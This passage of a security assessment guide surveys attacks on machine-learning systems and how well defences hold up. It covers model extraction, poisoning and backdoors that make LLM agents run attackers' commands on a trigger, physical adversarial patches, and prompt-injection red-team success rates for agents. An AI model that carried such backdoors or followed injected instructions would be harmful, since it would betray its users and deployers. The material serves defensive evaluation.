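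Zhang and colleagues also tried two ways of making stolen knowledge less useful. The first splits the training data into three parts, trains a model on each and deploys one, swapping it for another if someone steals it. Each model therefore learns from less data. Against the attacker who knew nothing, these models kept 10 to 12 percent accuracy, compared with 18 percent for one model trained on all the data. The second method scrambles the pixels of every picture before the model processes it, in a way an outsider would struggle to copy. This made the attacks much less effective however much the attacker knew, but it cut the model's ordinary accuracy by 20 percent. Zhang and colleagues left open what an attacker could do after learning about the scrambling. Defences tested only against fixed attacks tend to look stronger than they are, as *Hardening Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Model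 Cascades* (2018) observed of early attempts to protect models by training them on adversarial examples.

Despite these results, Zhang and colleagues advise the department to prioritize protecting its model parameters and training data. But a note to their report acknowledges that disclosure gave the attacker only a minor advantage in the experiment, and recommends weighing that advantage against the drawbacks of secrecy.

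### Detail of the system's replies

A system that returns more than just an answer gives an attacker more information to use. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) measured how much this helped in one extraction attack. A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the scores determine how likely each token is to come next. Some companies let customers see the probabilities of the top few tokens and raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Both features have legitimate uses, such as keeping output to a fixed format.

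The attack exploits the shape of the model's final layer, which calculates

scores = W × g(p).

Here p is the prompt and g(p) is a list of h numbers that the rest of the model produces from it. W is the table of parameters in the final layer, with one row for each token and h columns, so every list of scores is a combination of the same h columns. The number h, called the model's width, is usually a few thousand, while a vocabulary can contain about 100,000 tokens. In a made-up model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, the first two lists of scores would usually be independent, and every later one would be a combination of them. Someone who collects enough complete lists can therefore find the width by counting how many are independent. The same lists also reveal W, up to an unknown mathematical transformation.

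This method found the width to within one on five of six open models. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues then attacked five of its commercial models, and OpenAI confirmed the widths they found. Finding the width cost about $1 for a small model called ada, $2 for one called babbage, and $200 and $800 for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Copying the final layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. They didn't copy the final layers of the GPT-3.5 models, but estimated that doing so would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

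The attack worked at all three levels of detail in the replies, but it needed more queries when the replies gave less. When the attacker could see the probabilities of the top five tokens, each score took a quarter of a query to recover. With only the top token's probability, each score took one query, and the results were less precise. With no probabilities, the best method took 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times as many as with five. All these versions relied on customers being able to adjust scores, so removing that feature would have stopped them, but customers who used it properly would have lost it too.

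OpenAI and Google both changed their services after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack to them, so the prices are out of date. They also cover only the queries, not the work of devising the method. The attack copied only one layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the others and no immediate practical use for what they had copied. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists other parts that researchers have extracted separately, including prompts and the procedure a model uses to choose its next token. It then examines in theory when queries would be enough to copy the whole of a much simpler kind of language model. Carlini and colleagues' attack still shows assessors that a minor convenience in an interface can expose something the company regards as secret.

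### Number of queries allowed

These attacks were cheap but needed many queries: up to 2 million to find ada's width, up to 20 million to copy its final layer, and up to 40 million to find the width of a GPT-3.5 model. If a company allowed each account 10,000 queries a day, one account would need about 11 years to send 40 million, but 100 accounts would need only 40 days. The cap's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the company can recognise that the accounts belong to one person.

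Carlini and colleagues considered limiting the queries that adjust scores for any given prompt, but concluded that the company would have to pool all its users' records to enforce the limit, which would create privacy risks. They also note that attackers can often evade systems meant to detect suspicious patterns of queries. An attacker can also finish sooner by spending more money, because providers usually charge by the token but limit the number of queries, and a longer query can return more information.

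Query caps don't stop attacks that need few or no queries. RAND's attackers used practice models to build their altered pictures and sent the target no trial queries. The random-line attack that defeated a hardened digit recogniser took a median of six queries. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers typically needed tens or hundreds of thousands, so a strict cap would have stopped most of them. An assessor who credits a system for limiting queries should say which attack the limit is meant to stop.

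### Influence over the training data

Researchers studying poisoning long assumed that an attacker could get bad examples into the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out what this would cost. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses lapse, and whoever takes one over controls what later users download from it. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million pictures. Spending $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.05 percent of LAION-400M and at least 0.61 percent of FaceScrub, a much older and smaller collection of faces. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their addresses had lapsed.

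Carlini and colleagues tested a poisoning attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, without altering any public dataset. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. An attacker could have controlled those pictures for about $1,000. The model gave a picture the wrong label the attacker had chosen in 60 percent of cases. When the aim was instead to make a safety filter reject a harmless picture, the attack worked more than 90 percent of the time.

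They also showed that edits to Wikipedia could end up in training data even if volunteers undid them within minutes, because Wikipedia copied its articles for download on a predictable schedule. They proposed that Wikipedia copy articles in random order or hold back recent edits until moderators have had time to check them. For the image datasets, they recommended publishing a digital fingerprint of every picture so that users can reject any that have changed. Six of the ten datasets adopted this after the warning. Three datasets released later did not, perhaps because checking fingerprints also rejects pictures that their owners have only resized.

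In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest standard training set and 0.00016 percent of the largest. In 2023, researchers still described an attacker's influence mostly as a percentage of the training data, which made larger models look harder to poison because the same percentage of a larger dataset is more documents.

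Their explanation is that larger models see more clean text, which dilutes the poisoned text, but also learn more from each example. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that shapes how a model behaves. The backdoor in those experiments made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

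The figure of 250 may not apply to more complex attacks or larger models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is a much simpler goal than stealing data, and that the largest model in the experiment was far smaller than the leading ones. Souly and colleagues had not tested whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product. In a related experiment of theirs, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

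Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor with a more dangerous goal and followed it through the full course of training. They poisoned the text that three models first learned from, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents, which can run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They tried each request 32 times and counted a success if the agent ran the command at least once, so the chance on any single try is lower than their success rate.

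When 0.1 percent of the text was poisoned and the trigger could occur in ordinary requests, the attack succeeded on 92.7 percent of requests to the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. It succeeded on 51.9 percent for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 percent for the one with 0.6 billion. A rare trigger that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it succeeded only 10.5 percent of the time on the largest model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never ran the command without a trigger, so routine testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

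A dose of 0.1 percent was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the number that sufficed for gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, and the attack succeeded on 1.4 percent of requests. Neither this figure nor the lower one of 0.8 percent, from a run with 20 times as many documents, is precise, because each comes from a single training run. Even 1.4 percent could matter for an agent that handles millions of requests, if the attacker can get the trigger into its input. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment shows that larger models were easier to poison with a given dose, but not whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the training text grows.

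Clean training sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), attackers used fine-tuning to make models comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Clean preference training, which steers a model towards the answers people favour, then switched the backdoor off in models of three sizes. The same kind of training barely affected Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor, which fell only from 92.0 to 91.3 percent. Both teams used preference data about harmless answers from the same public collection. A likely reason the results differed is that such data directly counter a backdoor that produces harmful answers, but contain little about which commands an agent should run. An organisation that adapts somebody else's model therefore can't assume that clean training will remove a backdoor the model learned earlier.

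### How much each characteristic matters

The sizes in this table come from particular experiments, so an assessor should treat them as starting points for tests on the system being assessed.

| Characteristic | Direction of effect | Size of effect | How far it generalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the parameters | Helps evasion | 2 points more than data and architecture alone (Zhang and colleagues) | One weak classifier of tiny pictures, with every pixel open to change |
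| Knowledge of the architecture | Helps evasion | 3 to 6 points (Zhang and colleagues); attacks built on a practice model almost failed without it (Alecci and colleagues) | Depends on how wrong the guess is; worth little to hide if the design is a standard one |
| Access to the training data | Helps evasion | 2 to 5 points; blurring the attacker's own data cost 2 (Zhang and colleagues) | Very uniform pictures; real differences in data may cost more |
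| Balance between classes | Makes the rare class easier to disguise as the common one | Easy in that direction and very hard in the other, at a 20/80 split (Alecci and colleagues) | Image tasks with two classes; plausible for spam and malware filters |
| Detail of replies | More detail makes extraction cheaper | About 15 times fewer queries with five probabilities than with none (Carlini and colleagues, 2024) | One layer of older language models; providers have since changed their services |
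| Number of queries allowed | A cap slows extraction and trial-and-error evasion | Up to 2 million queries for a small model's width and 40 million for a larger one's (Carlini and colleagues, 2024) | Fails if the attacker has many accounts; irrelevant to attacks that rely on transfer |
| Influence over training data, simple goal | More poisoned documents help; their share of the data matters little | 250 documents worked and 100 did not (Souly and colleagues) | Gibberish backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, before further training |
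| Influence over training data, harmful action | More poisoned documents and larger models both help | 92.7% success with about 500,000 documents and an ordinary trigger; 1.4% with 2,500 and a rare one (Hu and colleagues) | Models of up to 4 billion parameters; at least one success in 32 tries; the low figure comes from one run |

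## Tests on physical systems and commercial products

Outside the laboratory, attackers often have to alter a real object and rely on a camera or radar to relay the change to the model. An attacker who can send a digital file may still have to get past several other checks in the product. Researchers have tested how much these obstacles hinder attacks, in staged field trials and on products in everyday use.

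### Printed patches seen from a drone

Zhang and colleagues studied a military scenario for RAND. One side uses AI to search camera footage, radar images and intercepted radio traffic for an important vehicle, and the other side tries to hide it. They assumed that the hiding side couldn't get into the searcher's computers and so had to alter the vehicle or the signals the vehicle sent.

For the camera test, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a remote property with dense foliage and open desert while a professional photographer filmed it by drone from heights of up to 400 feet. They printed patches, colourful patterns designed to distract a model, and put them on the Jeep and on the ground along its route. They tested the patches against three object-detection models, which have to find and label objects in a scene. They designed the patches with full knowledge of the models and used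 only colours that a printer can reproduce.

Adding the patches digitally to the images the models had trained on reduced detection to nearly zero for all three. The printed patches had much less effect. At about 100 feet they could still confuse a model, for instance by making it mistake the Jeep for two separate objects. Above that height the camera could no longer capture the patterns clearly, and the effect disappeared.

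Part of the gap may come from the change of scene. None of the models had a label for a Jeep, and two were trained on satellite images of built-up areas. Without patches, the models still located the Jeep in most frames, although one often labeled it a building. Zhang and colleagues show example frames but give no success rate for each height. Their test therefore shows that an almost perfect digital attack can fail in the field, but not how quickly it weakens.

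They infer that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against a surveillance aircraft, which might film from 25,000 feet up and 250 kilometres away. That would rule out patches on moving vehicles. However, a patch's effect depends on how many pixels it fills, so the 100-foot limit applies only to this camera and these patches. A longer lens could make a small patch legible from much further away. But the attacker doesn't choose the lens, and the defender can also run models at several image sizes, and a single pattern is unlikely to fool them all.

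### Thirty chances a second

Zhang and colleagues add that hiding a moving vehicle would be difficult even with an excellent patch. If the patch fools the model in 99 percent of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second, the model still detects the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. They consider this enough for well-designed software to track the vehicle.

The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. If so, the vehicle has only about a 5 percent chance of going undetected for ten seconds (0.99 to the power of 300). But neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The model would still detect the vehicle in 18 frames a minute on average, but all 18 could come within 0.6 seconds, perhaps as the vehicle turns a corner. One short burst of detections a minute would be much less useful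 for tracking. The figure of 3.3 seconds is therefore close to the best case for the defender, although the 99 percent success rate is generous to the attacker.

### Reflectors, static and slower recordings

The radar test was a simulation. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in radar images. They scored it by mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well it both found and identified the vehicles. They then calculated how a corner reflector, a cheap metal shape that strongly reflects radar, would look in these images. A reflector one foot wide makes a bright spot large enough to obscure nearby objects.

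The model scored 57 on ordinary images and 32 when a reflector sat at the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After Zhang and colleagues retrained the model on images with reflectors on the vehicles, it scored 56, so the attack works only until the defender notices it and retrains. The researchers also point out that bright spots draw attention and could prompt the defender to send a camera or ask a person to look. They didn't test larger reflectors, which they expect could hide a scene completely.

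For intercepted speech, one test compared a sophisticated attack with three simple changes to a recording. It targeted a model that identifies speakers and used Mandarin recordings of 100 people.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Adversarial attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate, which drops some of the information in the recording, was the easiest way to do the most harm. Reducing it by 10 percent did significant damage, and people couldn't hear the difference.

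This comparison puts the adversarial attack at a disadvantage, because its inventors designed it to fool speech-to-text software. When Zhang and colleagues used it that way, it always worked. In one case it made the software transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", though the recording sounded unchanged. The attack required full knowledge of the model and about a minute of computing for each second of speech. It also stopped working when they played the recording into a microphone and sent it by radio, because this added noise. The simple changes would be easier to spot for a defender with a large collection of normal recordings. A defender could also train the model on recordings at many sampling rates.

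### Is Comiter's military classifier easy to attack?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies, and that older kinds of deception are often cheaper and more effective. This seems to contradict Comiter, who judged a classifier of enemy aircraft easy to attack.

RAND and Comiter agree that an attacker who can collect similar data hardly needs the original training data. They disagree about how much that helps the attacker, because the drone test shows that even someone who knows everything about a model may be unable to make the attack work through the sensor. RAND tested no aircraft, and its radar attack was simulated, so the results undermine Comiter's reasoning more than his conclusion about that classifier.

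His verdict may even be right for a different reason. A system is easy to attack if an adversary can make it fail with little effort, whether or not the method involves machine learning. A speaker-identification model is easy to attack in this sense if lowering the recording's sampling rate can cripple it. The next question for someone deciding whether to use AI is whether the same trick would fool the alternative. A person listening to the recording would notice nothing wrong, so using AI adds a weakness. But some transmitters can put false information into a radar image and fool human analysts too, so giving up AI would not protect an army against them.

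RAND also didn't test two important kinds of attack. One is the use of decoys, which aim to make the system report objects that aren't there and so overwhelm the people who check its reports. The other is breaking into the defender's network and altering images on their way to the model. Zhang and colleagues excluded the second because it requires a cyberattack, and an intruder could then do more destructive things. But an intruder might prefer to alter images quietly and stay in the network. Digital patches cut detection to nearly zero, so the reassuring result of the drone test doesn't apply to such an intruder.

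### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Road signs are a better test of physical attacks on real products because many new cars recognise them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs under real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues examined whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general.

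Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. One car recognised stop signs, two recognised speed-limit signs, and one recognised both. The team chose three published methods for designing stickers that hide a sign from a recognition model. In earlier physical tests of all three methods, stickers designed on one model had also worked on others. The inventors hadn't released their code, so the team rebuilt the methods with the inventors' advice. They designed the stickers on two public practice models, without knowing how the cars' own software worked. They then drove the cars past the signs at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

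Researchers tested 30 combinations of five car-and-sign pairings, three attack methods and two practice models, trying each combination three times. Only two combinations worked, both on the stop sign in the same car, and they worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers' transfer tests. The method with the best reported rate, 89.8 percent, never worked, while one of the two successes came from a method with a reported rate of 18.9 percent. A method's success on research models was therefore a poor guide to its success on a given car.

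The two averages measure different things. Earlier studies generally counted the video frames in which a model missed the sign. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which still doesn't show whether the car or its driver would have run the stop sign. Three tries are also few, since an attack that works one time in five would fail three times in a row about half the time. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023, but they count all the cars sold by five brands, and for four of those brands they tested only one model.

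They suggest that the attacks failed partly because many cars store a sign once they detect it. To test this, they showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work during the whole approach, whereas a fake sign has to fool the car only once.

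A simplified version of their formula shows how large this difference can be. Divide the approach into m stretches, each long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and let x be the chance that the attack works in any one stretch. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = x^m

chance of showing a fake one = 1 − (1 − x)^m.

If x is 50 percent and there are five stretches, the chance of hiding a sign is 3 percent and the chance of showing a fake one is 97 percent. Like RAND's sum, the formula assumes that the stretches are independent. If an attack that works in one stretch usually works in the next, the gap between the two chances is smaller.

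When Wang and colleagues applied the full formula to measurements of the published attacks on research models, the success rate of one hiding method fell from 56.8 to 6.6 percent, even though the attacker knew the model completely. Another method can either hide signs or fake them. They calculated that, on unfamiliar models, it would succeed 12.4 percent of the time at hiding signs and 64.2 percent of the time at faking them. They didn't try fake signs on the cars. If the calculation is right, RAND's omission of decoys matters a great deal, because a surveillance system that stores every detection would be much easier to mislead with false objects than to hide from.

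Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. Two of the attacks worked on a car that stored stop signs, and every attack failed on the car that didn't store them. Differences between the cars' models and the practice models probably mattered too.

Wang and colleagues reported the successful attacks to the manufacturer of the affected car. Under their agreement with the companies, they name five car models but don't reveal which four they tested, so a buyer can't tell from the study which car has the weakness.

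### A malware detector in Gmail

Malware travels as a digital file, so an attacker's changes reach the detector intact. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects Gmail's attachment checks. They worked at Google and Google DeepMind and had the Gmail team's permission.

Gmail first checks an attachment for signs of known malware. File-type detectors then identify the file's type and send it to a scanner for that type. One detector, Magika, is a machine-learning model. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF as another file type, the PDF scanner may never examine it, so the attacker can get past the scanner without fooling it. Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used, so anyone could download an exact copy of the target.

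Nasr and colleagues tested 1,130 files of 113 types. Changing five bytes made Magika mislabel about 90 percent of them, but some of those files might no longer have opened. For seven common formats, they then changed only bytes that a file can lose without harm. Thirteen such changes caused Magika to mislabel the file in 90 percent of cases, and with more changes the attack always worked. Magika reads at most 1,536 bytes of a file, so 13 bytes are a little under 1 percent of that maximum.

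They also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to another account of their own, and it arrived. They chose a file that popular antivirus products didn't already detect, and they also had to get past Gmail's other file-type checks. They had to send the PDF without its usual file extension, so some computers might not know how to open it, though one version of Linux opened it correctly. This test was a proof of concept. The 90 percent success rate is for attacks on Magika, and the rate against Gmail as a whole could be much lower.

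The researchers then looked for a defence that would let Google keep a public version of Magika. Retraining a private version with different random settings reduced the success rate of a ten-byte attack from 90 to 35 percent, but attackers could regain much of that success by designing the attack on several practice models. Training the model on adversarial examples helped against small changes, but training on examples with 15 altered bytes cut its accuracy on ordinary files from 99 to below 90 percent.

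The defence they chose scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, using one round of a standard encryption method. Against this defence, an attacker who had trained 512 practice models needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 percent of the time. RAND had tried a similar idea by shuffling the pixels of pictures, which greatly reduced accuracy. Scrambling the bytes reduced accuracy only slightly, perhaps because file types differ so clearly that light scrambling leaves the differences intact. It also added less than a microsecond per file. Google has put the defence into Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks no longer work there.

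The rise from 13 bytes to 50 may make the attack look harder than it is. Nobody looks at a malware file to check that it seems normal, and most common formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a motivated attacker could change more bytes. The more important gain is that attackers can no longer get a copy of Gmail's model by downloading the public one. An attacker who obtained the key, or who could send a very large number of trial messages, might still get through.

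### Are attacks on intrusion detectors impractical?

A network intrusion detection system monitors the traffic on an organisation's network and alerts staff to suspected break-ins. Many researchers have shown that small changes to their input can fool machine-learning versions of these systems. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) argue that hardly any of these attacks would work in practice. They first posted the draft in 2023 and revised it in March 2026.

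Their argument rests on what the attacker can see and change. Other software turns the traffic into features, such as the length of the largest packet or the duration of a connection, and the detector's model receives only these features. Most published attacks change the features directly, but a real attacker can only change the packets and doesn't know which features the detector uses. One change to a packet may alter several features at once, and some features depend on the target's replies, which the attacker doesn't control. The altered traffic must also remain valid and still do its damage. Finally, unlike a spammer, who can use a test account to see which messages get through, an outsider can't see which attempts the detector missed, because the alerts go to the organisation's staff.

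After reviewing the research since 2022, elShehaby and Matrawy found three approaches that might work, and a problem with each:

- An attacker can pad packets with random bytes, which takes no knowledge of the detector. Without feedback, though, the padding may make the traffic easier to detect.
- An attacker can try to infer the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times. These vary for many other reasons, and the attacker needs long access to the network, which raises the risk of discovery.
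- An attacker can build a practice model from captured traffic. The study that did this assumed that the attacker had half of the detector's training data.

They also tested whether regular retraining would weaken an attack. They built three detectors from a public 2018 dataset, retrained them each day, and attacked them with full knowledge of the models. Attacks based on the current model did severe damage. When the attacker's knowledge was one day out of date, all three detectors were again more than 90 percent accurate, even though the new training data contained no adversarial examples.

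This result covers only three days and a detector the researchers built themselves, and the attackers didn't adapt. The Gmail study suggests that adapting would help them, since attackers there overcame retraining by using several practice models. Yesterday's model may therefore still be useful to an attacker even if an organisation retrains its detector daily.

In their next paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026), elShehaby and Matrawy compared about 2,200 combinations of detector design and attack settings. Simple networks with one hidden layer and about 30 features resisted best. When the attacker could make the largest changes, attacks on this design succeeded less than 30 percent of the time, compared with more than 50 percent for deeper networks trained on adversarial examples. The attackers had full knowledge of the model and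 could change its input features directly, which the researchers call highly unrealistic. They chose these conditions because they expected a design that held up to do even better against weaker attackers.

That reasoning is flawed because the simple design may be hard to fool with these particular attacks but not in general. Its strength is attributed partly to a mathematical property of its units that hides from the attacker which way to change an input. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had warned in 2018 that defences of this kind often fail against attackers who search in another way.

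The claim that attacks are impractical is still persuasive when the attacker is an outsider using the sophisticated methods in the research literature, because an outsider lacks the knowledge, control and feedback those methods need. It is weaker when the attacker is an insider, or has already taken over a computer on the network and can try random padding with little effort. In their March draft, elShehaby and Matrawy themselves say that the three remaining approaches could be "lethal". Neither paper tested a commercial detector, so an organisation would have to test its own product to learn how easy it is to evade.

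## Red-team trials of language models and agents

Developers of language models test their own products, and several publish the results. The tests matter most for agents, which may have access to a browser, an email account or a customer database. A successful prompt injection lets an outsider use that access. In a red-team trial, people or an automated attacker attempt such attacks, usually with simulated tools and invented data.

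Most trials report the share of single attempts that succeed. Some report the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, and a few report the hours that experts needed for a first success. The choice of measure makes a large difference. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred on the same benchmark.

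### From one attempt to many

The formula for the chance of showing a car a fake sign also works for repeated attacks on a language model. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability q, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

If q is 1 percent and k is 100, the result is about 63 percent. At the same q, an attacker who tries 69 times has an even chance of succeeding at least once.

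The formula is easy to apply to any published rate, but it fits the measurements badly. The table compares it with figures for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder, figures for Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's report, and figures for two later models quoted in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026).

| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
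|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured figure is lower every time. One likely reason is that q is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. If attacks succeed 2 percent of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, the average is 1 percent, but 100 attempts on each task will break only 43 percent of the tasks. An organisation whose own task is in the first half faces an 87 percent chance of a successful attack over those 100 attempts, so the average would lead it to underestimate its risk.

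Attempts may also repeat each other. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against the same small model on 560 tasks. One tool succeeded on 68.75 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, and the other succeeded on 33.39 percent and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tested both versions with new attacks on 40 tasks known to be vulnerable. At worst, the attacks succeeded on 19 tasks against the version trained on the larger collection and on 11 against the other version.

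The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few successful attacks, so the larger collection contained more copies but not more kinds of attack. Forty tasks is a small sample, though the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. If a vendor reports that its agent withstood thousands of attacks, a buyer should ask how many different kinds there were. Someone who has failed with one version of an attack will probably fail with a close copy, so success over many attempts is less likely than the formula implies.

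Learning, by contrast, raises the estimate, because an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can make a better one. If the chance of success starts at 1 percent and rises to 2 percent after 50 failures, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 78 percent, compared with 63 percent if it stays at 1 percent. The same researchers found that attacks from a standard collection got past their best-defended agents less than 0.5 percent of the time on average, while attackers who could rewrite their attacks about 250 times exploited up to 10 percent of the 40 weak spots. The two tests used different tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of rewriting. The 10 percent is also far below the 71 percent that the formula gives for 250 independent attempts at 0.5 percent each.

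The formula usually gives too high a figure for a fixed list of attacks. If q comes from such a list, the formula may give too low a figure for a skilled person who gets feedback, because that person's later attempts will be better than anything on the list. An assessor can use the formula for a first estimate, but should prefer a rate measured for about as many attempts as a real attacker could make.

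### The 2025 agent competition

The company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break AI models. From 8 March to 6 April 2025 it held one on agents, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, and by several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

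The organisers built 44 scenarios around 22 models from eight developers. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and participants had to make it reveal another patient's record. In another, they had to make a sales agent charge ten times the legal maximum for insulin. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, but they saw at once whether an attempt had worked, so they could adapt. Winners shared $171,800 in prizes. Automated judges scored the attempts, and experts from the British and American government institutes ruled on appeals.

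Dividing successes by attempts gives a success rate of about 3.4 percent. The organisers report 12.7 percent because they divide by user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks that participants typed straight into the chat. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8 percent for indirect attacks and 4.2 percent for direct ones. The direct and indirect attacks used different scenarios, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the figures suggest that an agent that reads outside material needs a separate test, because its resistance to hostile users is little evidence that it will resist hostile documents.

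Participants made all 22 models commit every kind of violation in the contest. The organisers then tried the attacks that had worked on one model against the others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones, and models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. One attack could be reused by changing only the harmful task. It worked on 58 percent of the target behaviours with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and on 33 percent with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

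The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. A single attempt produced violations for 20 to 60 percent of the behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten attempts the rate approached 100 percent for most models. These rates apply to an attacker who starts with a collection of proven attacks. A beginner would succeed much less often, but attackers can share what works.

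The organisers found at most a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. GPT-4.5, for example, was much larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally more resistant. Resistance has improved since then. According to TechFeed, Anthropic stopped using the benchmark built from these attacks because its newer models had nearly saturated it, leaving little room to measure further progress.

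Gray Swan has since held more contests. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, wrote up one on indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests, covers a larger contest from November 2026, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8 percent. The rate ranged from 0.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

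Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, succeeded at all. If every message had the same 2.8 percent chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have succeeded at least once 94 percent of the time, and the average participant sent more than 1,200. Most of those who never succeeded must therefore have given up early or been much less skilled than the average suggests. Using the 2.8 percent rate will probably overstate the danger from an ordinary nuisance attacker and will understate the danger from an expert.

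### Rates in developers' reports

A system card is a developer's published report on a new model and the tests the developer ran on it. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives the rates quoted by Schneier: an attacker succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15. The attacks came from a benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the two government institutes, and which contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed. On the same benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5 percent of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

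OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports an attack success rate of 8.5 percent within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. Gray Swan also ran this test, but with 1,810 attacks from its contests of early 2026. Astra's rate is about four times that of Opus 5, but the two models faced different lists of attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 27.0 percent on OpenAI's list and 20.0 percent on Anthropic's. Compared with Sol on the same list, Astra's rate was about two thirds lower and Opus 5's was nine tenths lower. This comparison still favours Opus 5, but by less than the raw figures do, and comparing ratios across two lists is only a rough guide.

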